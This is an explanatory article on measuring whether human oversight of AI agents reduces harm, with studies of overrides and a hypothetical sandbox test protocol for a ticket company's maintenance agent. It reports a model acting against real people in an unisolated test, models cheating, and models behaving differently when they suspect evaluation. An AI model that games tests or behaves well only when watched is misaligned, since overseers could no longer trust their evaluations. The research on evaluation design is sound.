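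The replay also has to match the original run. Canale and Soulis repeated every recorded action and checked that each result was identical before changing anything. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that some earlier methods do not report how closely their replays match the original. A simulated shop is easier to restore to an earlier state than a real one, where a customer may have already read an email.

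When no saved state is available, researchers can run the same tasks from the beginning with and without oversight. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) did this with an AI critic that predicted when an agent would fail, then either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. As the break-even rule for overrides implies, such a critic raises the success rate only if it rescues more tasks from failure than it causes to fail.

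Given a failing run and a successful one, the critic would rate the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. Its interventions nevertheless cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 on a question-answering test from 64% to between 35% and 39%. In a household simulation where another model, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded only 5.8% of the time, the interventions raised the rate to 8.6% at best. An accurate overseer can therefore do harm if the agent handles corrections badly, especially when the agent was likely to succeed without them.

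Matched runs give a fair estimate of the overall change, but the counts of rescued and ruined tasks are partly due to chance. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, and the intervention has no effect. It would still appear to rescue about 25 tasks and ruin about 25. These cancel out in the total, but someone reading the list of ruined tasks could easily blame the overseer for them.

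### What would the car have done?

Waymo simulated what its cars would have done if their safety drivers had not taken over, because the same moment on a real street can't be replayed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, mostly driven in 2019 with a trained person behind the wheel.

For each takeover, the researchers gave the car's software its recorded position, speed and sensor readings and simulated the next few seconds. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else on the road. An overlap didn't necessarily mean a crash. For example, suppose the safety driver kept going when the software would have braked for a pedestrian. The car behind had no reason to slow down, but it probably would have if the Waymo had braked. So when paths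 overlapped, the researchers replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted.

| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts without a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Injury unlikely | 14 | 16 |
| Light injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Light injury possible, airbag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so nearly all had no crash to prevent, at least within those few seconds. But the takeovers appear to have prevented 29 contacts, including five that would have set off an airbag. This is good evidence that safety drivers reduced harm compared with letting that version of the software keep driving.

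It doesn't fully measure the net effect, because the published counts don't separate out any collisions that takeovers caused. Waymo's models also gave each road user a single predicted reaction, while a real driver might have been looking elsewhere. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". The method is most convincing over a few seconds, and would be much less convincing for an agent whose actions affect people for weeks.

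### Reviewers who differ

Some courts and offices already assign cases to reviewers more or less at random. Each reviewer then gets a similar mix of cases, so differences in their results reflect how they decide rather than which cases they had.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used this comparison to study bail judges in a large US city who could override an algorithm. As in Wisconsin, nobody knows what a detained person would have done if released. But lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, which reveals some of the missing outcomes.

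Suppose three judges see similar groups of defendants whom the algorithm would release. The judges release 70%, 80% and 90%, and of those released, 10%, 11% and 12% respectively miss court or face a new arrest. Extending this trend to 100% suggests that about 13% would do so if a judge released everyone in the group, as the algorithm would. Angelova and colleagues made estimates of this kind at many cut-offs, then compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. This prevents a judge from looking better just by detaining more people.

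Overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. The better judges overrode it about as often as the worse ones, so their override rates wouldn't have identified them.

The estimate depends on extending the line correctly and on judges trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law there requires. The results held up when the researchers changed their method of extrapolation and their definition of misconduct. They differ from the results in Wisconsin, where the judge did better than the algorithm. The two studies covered different courts and algorithms, and they also made different comparisons. The Wisconsin algorithm recommended cash bail more often than the judge demanded it, and the trial counted unnecessary bail as a mistake. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences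 in strictness from their comparison.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) used the random assignment of parole officers to study the effect of overriding an algorithm's recommendations. When officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, fewer people reoffended. This supports letting officers override the algorithm, if the reduction in reoffending is worth the cost of the extra supervision. By itself, it doesn't show that officers chose the right people for stricter supervision, because it might have reduced reoffending no matter who received it.

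### Effects without any intervention

The way oversight is set up can change the outcome of a run even when nobody intervenes. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies with 48 people. The agent took fewer problematic actions when people oversaw it through its plan, but people did not become correspondingly better at correcting the ones that remained. An evaluation that counted only successful interventions would have missed much of the benefit.

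A recommendation can also change how people make decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results suggest that the recommendation both informed judges and changed the personal consequences of certain decisions. For example, a judge might expect less blame for releasing someone if an official tool had recommended it.

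Oversight may also encourage people to take more risks. In the example of the 1,000 jobs, suppose the company feels safer with overseers in place and gives the agent 150 hard jobs instead of 100, while the overseers step in at the same rates. Expected harms rise to about 42, compared with 39 without oversight, even though oversight still reduces the harm from a typical hard job. The comparison would also have to include any harm the 50 extra jobs would have caused if someone else had done them.

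Replaying runs or withholding single overrides can't detect this, because both begin after someone has chosen the job. Randomising whole arrangements can detect it, but only if people can still choose which jobs to give the agent. *Plan-Then-Execute* fixed the tasks in advance, so it couldn't have found such an effect.

### When the average falls but disasters rise

Suppose the overseers' interventions also create a 1 in 100,000 chance per run of a disaster that is 500 times as bad as an ordinary harm. This adds 5 units of expected harm per 1,000 runs, for a total of 36.8. That is still below the 39 expected without oversight, so oversight reduces average harm even though it makes a disaster possible. If the disaster were 1,000 times as bad, the total would be 41.8 and oversight would do more harm than good.

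A trial of 1,000 runs would have a 99% chance of containing no disaster, so oversight would probably appear to help in both cases. Reporting harms separately by severity, as Waymo did, at least lets readers see where data is lacking. Waymo's table has no severe injuries, but fatal crashes are too rare, even with human drivers, for 6.1 million miles to be enough to measure their rate. Evaluators can simulate dangerous situations to learn how overseers respond, but they need another way to estimate how often those situations occur.

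### What remains unsolved

Even with a good design, evaluators have to decide what counts as success. Gaube and colleagues list evaluating oversight among the field's open problems. They write that regulators' criteria are hard to make measurable, and that standard methods may not work for a system made up of people, technology and an organisation. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies. A checklist can show that a trained person has a stop button, but not how much harm that person prevents.

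Existing research fills only part of the gap. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. These tasks may leave out the pressures of real work, such as productivity targets, which Gaube and colleagues note can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

Gaube and colleagues raise several problems that a one-off trial of real-time oversight would miss:

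- Attackers can target the oversight itself, for example by flooding people with false alarms. A test that includes only honest mistakes by the AI wouldn't reveal this.
- Overseers' skills may fade, so an arrangement that reduces harm in its first month might not do so two years later.
- People may be unable to oversee many interacting agents in real time. Such systems may need limits built in before deployment, and evaluators would then have to compare human oversight with those limits as well.

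They also leave open when it is reasonable to make a person responsible for oversight, and what should happen where meaningful oversight isn't possible. Overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or managers caused, and a count of accidents would leave out this harm. Some scholars question whether human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons is ethically defensible, and a measured reduction in expected harm would not settle that objection.

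## How would such a test be run from start to finish?

An organisation can test one oversight arrangement on one system without settling all of those questions. The protocol described here is a hypothetical example that nobody has run. Its rates, scores and group sizes are assumptions unless they come from a named source or a standard formula.

A company that sells train tickets uses an AI agent to maintain its software services. The agent installs updates, restarts services that have failed, frees up disk space and repairs databases. Engineers watch it and can correct it, after which it carries on. The company wants to know whether these corrections lead to more serious harm than leaving the agent alone, stopping it or taking over the job.

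### Describing the arrangement and sealing the sandbox

The company first writes down which engineers oversee the agent, what they can see and do, when they should step in, and how many agents each of them watches. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for this. When they applied it to hiring, they found that it could be unclear which of two formally designated overseers was responsible. The company can fix a problem like that before it spends money on a test.

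The test takes place in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the services with simulated customers. It should have no internet connection and no passwords that work elsewhere. AISI's test of Mythos 5 lacked this isolation, and the model acted against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) has since written that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

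Each run is one maintenance job of up to 30 minutes. The simulation then continues for another four simulated hours, because a deleted backup may do no harm until someone needs it.

### Scoring the harms

The people responsible for the services list the possible harms and score them before anyone sees a result.

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Customers can't buy tickets for up to 10 minutes | 1 |
| Customers can't buy tickets for more than 10 minutes | 10 |
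| The system charges customers twice | 20 |
| The company permanently loses customer records | 200 |
| Customers' payment details leak | 1,000 |

A harm is *serious* if it scores 10 or more. An outage counts the same whether the agent caused it or an engineer caused it by stopping the agent halfway through an update.

The company reports both the share of runs with serious harm and the total score, because the two can rank results differently. Twenty long outages score 200, while ten long outages and one leak score 1,100 despite being fewer incidents. The share is the main outcome, because a total that depends on a single leak is largely a matter of chance.

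### Running the same jobs in four ways

| Arm of the test | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Nothing, and the agent keeps only its automatic safeguards |
| Stop only | Stop the agent, after which an on-call engineer picks up the job an hour later |
| Partial override | Replace an action or edit a file, then let the agent resume |
| Full takeover | Disengage the agent and finish the job by hand |

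The hour's wait after a stop matches what would happen in the company's real work. If a run ended as soon as the agent stopped, the test would leave out the harm done by unfinished jobs and make stopping look safer than it is.

A computer assigns jobs to arms and engineers at random, so that the hard jobs don't end up mostly in one arm. No engineer sees the same job twice. The engineers have to know what they are allowed to do, but the people who score the harms don't know which arm a run came from. The result includes every run, even those in which nobody intervened.

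### Real faults and false alarms

Suppose 4% of the company's real jobs contain a fault that could cause serious harm, and half of these faults do so if nobody steps in. The agent alone then causes serious harm in 2% of jobs. Researchers build faults into the sandbox at the same rate:

- A list of live databases is out of date, so the agent treats one of them as a spare copy.
- A monitoring tool reports that a healthy service has failed.
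- An update works at quiet times but blocks payments when many customers buy at once.

All three faults are in the agent's surroundings, so the agent decides how to respond. Researchers could instead insert a wrong action into its work, but engineers would then be correcting a mistake the agent might never make.

In another 10% of jobs, the agent is right but looks wrong. It might delete a folder called "customer backups" that holds only duplicates, or switch off a server after moving all its customers to another one. These jobs let the company count false overrides.

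Every 1,140 runs therefore include about 46 with a fault, 114 that only look wrong and 980 ordinary ones. If engineers wrongly override the agent in 12 of the 114, the estimated rate of wrongful overrides in such runs is about 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 18%.

A test that contained only faulty runs would miss much of the harm that oversight can do. The agent alone would cause serious harm in about 23 of the 1,140 runs. Suppose engineers prevent 13 of these harms, but the total still rises to 46. Ten of the original harms remain, so the engineers must have caused harm in 36 runs that would have gone well. Only 23 of the faulty runs would have gone well without the engineers, so at least 13 of the 36 had no fault.

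### Realistic overseers

The overseers are the company's own on-call engineers, working their normal shifts on their normal screens. If an engineer usually watches four agents while answering messages, the test has to include the other three agents and the messages.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They might well have caught more errors with a whole day, but that result would not apply to overseers who have only 20 minutes.

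Faas and colleagues also adopt four requirements for an effective overseer: the means to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and the motivation to do the job properly. Self-control can fail when people are tired, so a test held on a quiet afternoon could overstate how well the same engineers perform on a night shift.

### Varying delay and handbacks

Control theory predicts more harm when corrections are late and when control changes hands too often. The main runs use the company's ordinary screen and rules, so that they measure the arrangement it actually has. A further 600 partial-override runs vary two things:

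- The screen shows the agent's actions either 5 seconds or 2 minutes after they happen.
- The engineer either makes three corrections and then hands control back, or hands it back after each correction.

Every fault in these runs takes three corrections to fix, so the second comparison changes the number of handbacks but not the amount of correcting. Half of the runs contain a fault, which gives engineers plenty of reasons to step in. If serious harm occurs in 20% of runs with the short delay and 30% with the long one, 300 runs of each kind would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same number of runs would give the same chance of detecting a difference of that size in the handback comparison.

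Delay and frequent handbacks might also each be safe alone but harmful together, as Eslami and Yu's shared stability budget implies. Detecting this combined effect takes about four times as many runs as detecting an equally large effect of delay alone. With 600 runs, the company would probably detect it only if it were very large.

### How many runs?

The number of runs depends on the smallest rise in harm that the company wants to detect. Let p₁ be the rate of serious harm without intervention and p₂ the rate with it. Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference (the *significance level*) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the *power*). Each arm then needs

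n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 2% to 4%, this is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs per arm.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but 30 runs overseen by one engineer are not. A careless engineer may miss fault after fault. Statisticians describe how alike one person's runs are with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is 0 if they are no more alike than anyone else's and 1 if they all end the same way. If each engineer oversees m runs, the number of runs has to be multiplied by

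1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 30 runs per engineer and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.45.

| Rise in serious harm | Independent runs per arm | Runs per arm at 30 per engineer | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 9,360 | 312 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 2,790 | 93 |
| 2% to 6% | 370 | 910 | 31 |

The no-intervention arm has no engineers, so 1,140 runs are enough there. The same 93 engineers can work in each of the other three arms, in random order. With the 600 extra runs, the whole test comes to about 10,100 runs.

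Extra runs can't make up for too few engineers. At a ρ of 0.05, 38 engineers can never provide more information than 38/0.05 = 760 independent runs, however many runs they complete. Few ticket sellers employ 93 on-call engineers, so several companies might have to share a test, or this company could settle for detecting a rise to 6%. It should also run a small pilot first to estimate ρ, since 0.05 is only a guess. Reusing a few faults reduces the information in much the same way as reusing a few engineers.

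A harm that never occurs during the test may still occur in real use. If there is no harm in n independent runs, the highest rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. No leak in 300 runs therefore rules out only leak rates above about 1%. For a company that runs 1,000 jobs a week, that would still allow ten leaks a week. If ten engineers oversaw 30 of those runs each, the 300 runs would be worth only about 122 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 2.4%.

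### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before the first run, the company publishes its main outcome, its main comparison, the subgroups it will examine and the number of runs after which it will stop. Otherwise it could end the test when the result happened to look good, or keep searching for an outcome that favoured its arrangement.

The main comparison is partial override against no intervention. Testing partial override against all three alternatives at the 5% level would raise the chance of at least one false alarm to up to about 14%. Using a stricter level for each comparison would solve this, but would require about 1,520 independent runs per arm instead of 1,140. The company could instead report the other two comparisons with confidence intervals and treat them as less certain.

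### When faults are rare or people feel watched

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and this prevalence effect can be large. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Searching a picture for a few seconds is different from watching an agent for half an hour, so the effect may not be the same size. If it were, a company that tested its engineers only on sets of runs in which half were faulty would expect them to miss 70 of every 1,000 faults, but they would miss several times as many when faults were rare.

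This is why the main runs contain faults at the natural rate, even though the company then learns little from most of these runs about how well engineers catch faults. The company can also measure the effect by comparing the share of faults that the same engineers catch in the main runs with the share they catch in the 600 extra runs. The extra runs come last so that engineers don't start the main runs expecting faults.

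People also tend to behave better when they know someone is watching. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring using an electronic monitoring system* (Srigley et al., 2014) found that hospital staff used hand-hygiene dispensers about three times as often when an auditor could see them. Similarly, an engineer who knows a run is a test may read every line the agent writes.

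The company could reduce this effect by mixing test jobs into ordinary shifts. Engineers would agree to this beforehand but wouldn't know which jobs were tests. Someone might dismiss a real emergency as a test, so engineers would have to treat every job as real. The company could then check whether they override the agent about as often in the test as they did in the months before it.

### When the agent suspects a test

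The agent may recognise the test too. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the test.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic looked for cases in which a model's internal workings linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts it audited. Cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

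Other evidence is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt also stated that the environment was part of a benchmark. Peralice calls the work very tentative.

By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions.

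Either kind of behaviour could bias the ticket company's result. If the agent is more careful in the test, engineers have fewer faults to correct but can still spoil just as many good actions, so oversight looks worse than it is. If the agent is clumsier in the test, oversight looks better than it is. Using the same jobs in every arm doesn't remove this bias. The agent could also be more suspicious in some arms than in others, for instance if an odd human correction makes it think it is in a test.

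The company can make the sandbox more convincing by basing the jobs in it on records of real maintenance work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a similar method, in which researchers take real conversations with the personal details removed and see how a new model would respond. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* extends this method to agents that use tools.

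The company can also measure how much the agent's suspicion that it is being tested affects the results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so. The company could do the same, then repeat some no-intervention runs, adding a line to some that says the job is a test and a line to others that says what the test measures. These runs are cheap because they need no engineers. If the rate of harm stays at about 2% in all of them, the agent's suspicions probably matter little. If it changes to 0.5% or 5%, the company should be much less confident that the main result will hold in real use.

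### What each result would mean

| Result for partial override | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Less serious harm than in all three other arms | Begin using it in stages |
| Less harm than no intervention, but more than stop only | Oversight helps, but engineers should stop the agent instead of correcting it |
| More harm than no intervention | This arrangement adds risk, so withdraw or redesign it |
| More harm only with long delays or repeated handbacks | Keep it, with a faster screen or a rule for handing control back |
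| Less harm overall, but more in database jobs | Keep it for other jobs, and test stopping or takeover again for databases |
| No clear difference from no intervention | Look at the confidence interval before deciding |
| Fewer serious harms, but one leak | Find out how the leak happened before using it |
| Too much harm in every arm | Don't use the agent for this work |

Even if partial override does worse than no intervention, stopping the agent or taking over might still be safest, so the test includes both.

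If oversight appears to cause harm in only one kind of job, the result may be due to chance. When the company examines ten kinds of job and oversight has no effect on any of them, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference. The harm is more likely to be real if it has a clear mechanism, such as engineers correcting databases that the agent has only half converted. Even then, the company should repeat the test on that kind of job alone. Meanwhile, it can withdraw partial override for databases as a precaution, as long as stopping or takeover did no worse there.

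An inconclusive result doesn't show that oversight is harmless. Suppose serious harm occurs in 23 of 1,140 independent runs without intervention and 25 of 1,140 with it. The confidence interval for the effect of intervention runs from a decrease of 1.0 percentage points to an increase of 1.4, so oversight could still be raising the rate of serious harm from 2% to about 3.4%.

### From the test to real use

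After a good result, the company starts with work where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as internal tools that customers never see. It might move on to minor customer services after 300 jobs without serious harm, and to payments after another 3,000. If the jobs are independent, the 3/n rule rules out a rate of serious harm above about 1% at the first step and 0.1% at the second. If the true rate is close to 2%, the company will almost certainly see a case of serious harm before the agent handles payments.

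The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation than on testing before release. It points out that the most worrying behaviour of Anthropic's Mythos Preview emerged only when staff were using the model under monitoring. The ticket company should therefore name someone who must approve each stage and can reverse that approval.

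Several events should trigger a repeat of the test:

- The company installs a new version of the agent or gives it new powers.
- The engineers' screen, workload or rules for stepping in change.
- Many of the engineers leave.
- Engineers override the agent much more or much less often than they did in the test.
- A serious harm occurs that the test did not include.

A new version is especially likely to invalidate the result if engineers rely on reading the agent's reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

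The company doesn't always have to repeat all 10,100 runs for a new version of the agent. It can repeat the no-intervention arm each time without using any engineers' time. If the agent's rate of serious harm has fallen sharply, the company also needs to repeat the arms with people, because engineers then have to make fewer false overrides to break even.

### Putting the result in a safety case

In the ticket company's safety case, its evidence-based argument about risk, the overall claim might be that the agent can maintain the ticket services at an acceptable level of risk under this oversight arrangement. Several smaller claims would have to support it:

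- Serious harm occurs in no more than an agreed share of jobs.
- Letting engineers correct the agent does not lead to more harm than the alternatives.
- The jobs, engineers and workload in the test were like the real ones.
- Backups and limited permissions keep a rare failure from becoming a disaster.
- The company will notice if any of these claims stops being true.

The test provides direct evidence for the first two. Comparing override rates in the test with those in real work would help with the third. The fourth needs separate evidence, such as a drill in which staff restore the services from a backup. If the test shows that oversight doesn't reduce harm, the company has to include that result in the safety case and can no longer count the engineers as a safeguard.

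In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI calls the ability to monitor its models "a core pillar" of its safety cases. The study also gives reasons to expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A safety case that depends on engineers reading this reasoning therefore needs to expire after a set date or model version.

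### What the test cannot reach

No test of this size can measure very rare catastrophes. To rule out a disaster rate above one in a million jobs, the company would need about three million independent runs without a disaster. At 30 minutes each, with one engineer per run, this would take 100 full-time engineers about eight years. Limits on what the agent can do, such as denying it access to the only copy of the backups, protect better because they don't depend on estimating the disaster rate.

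The result also doesn't extend to systems more capable than the one tested. A better agent may make fewer mistakes that are harder for engineers to recognise, or make changes too quickly for anyone to follow. An agent that could reliably recognise tests, and behaved well only in them, would produce a reassuring result however many runs the company added. The company also can't assume that each new version will behave much like the last. In peralice's experiment, the line about the benchmark reduced cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%, a far smaller drop than for its successor, Fable 5.2.
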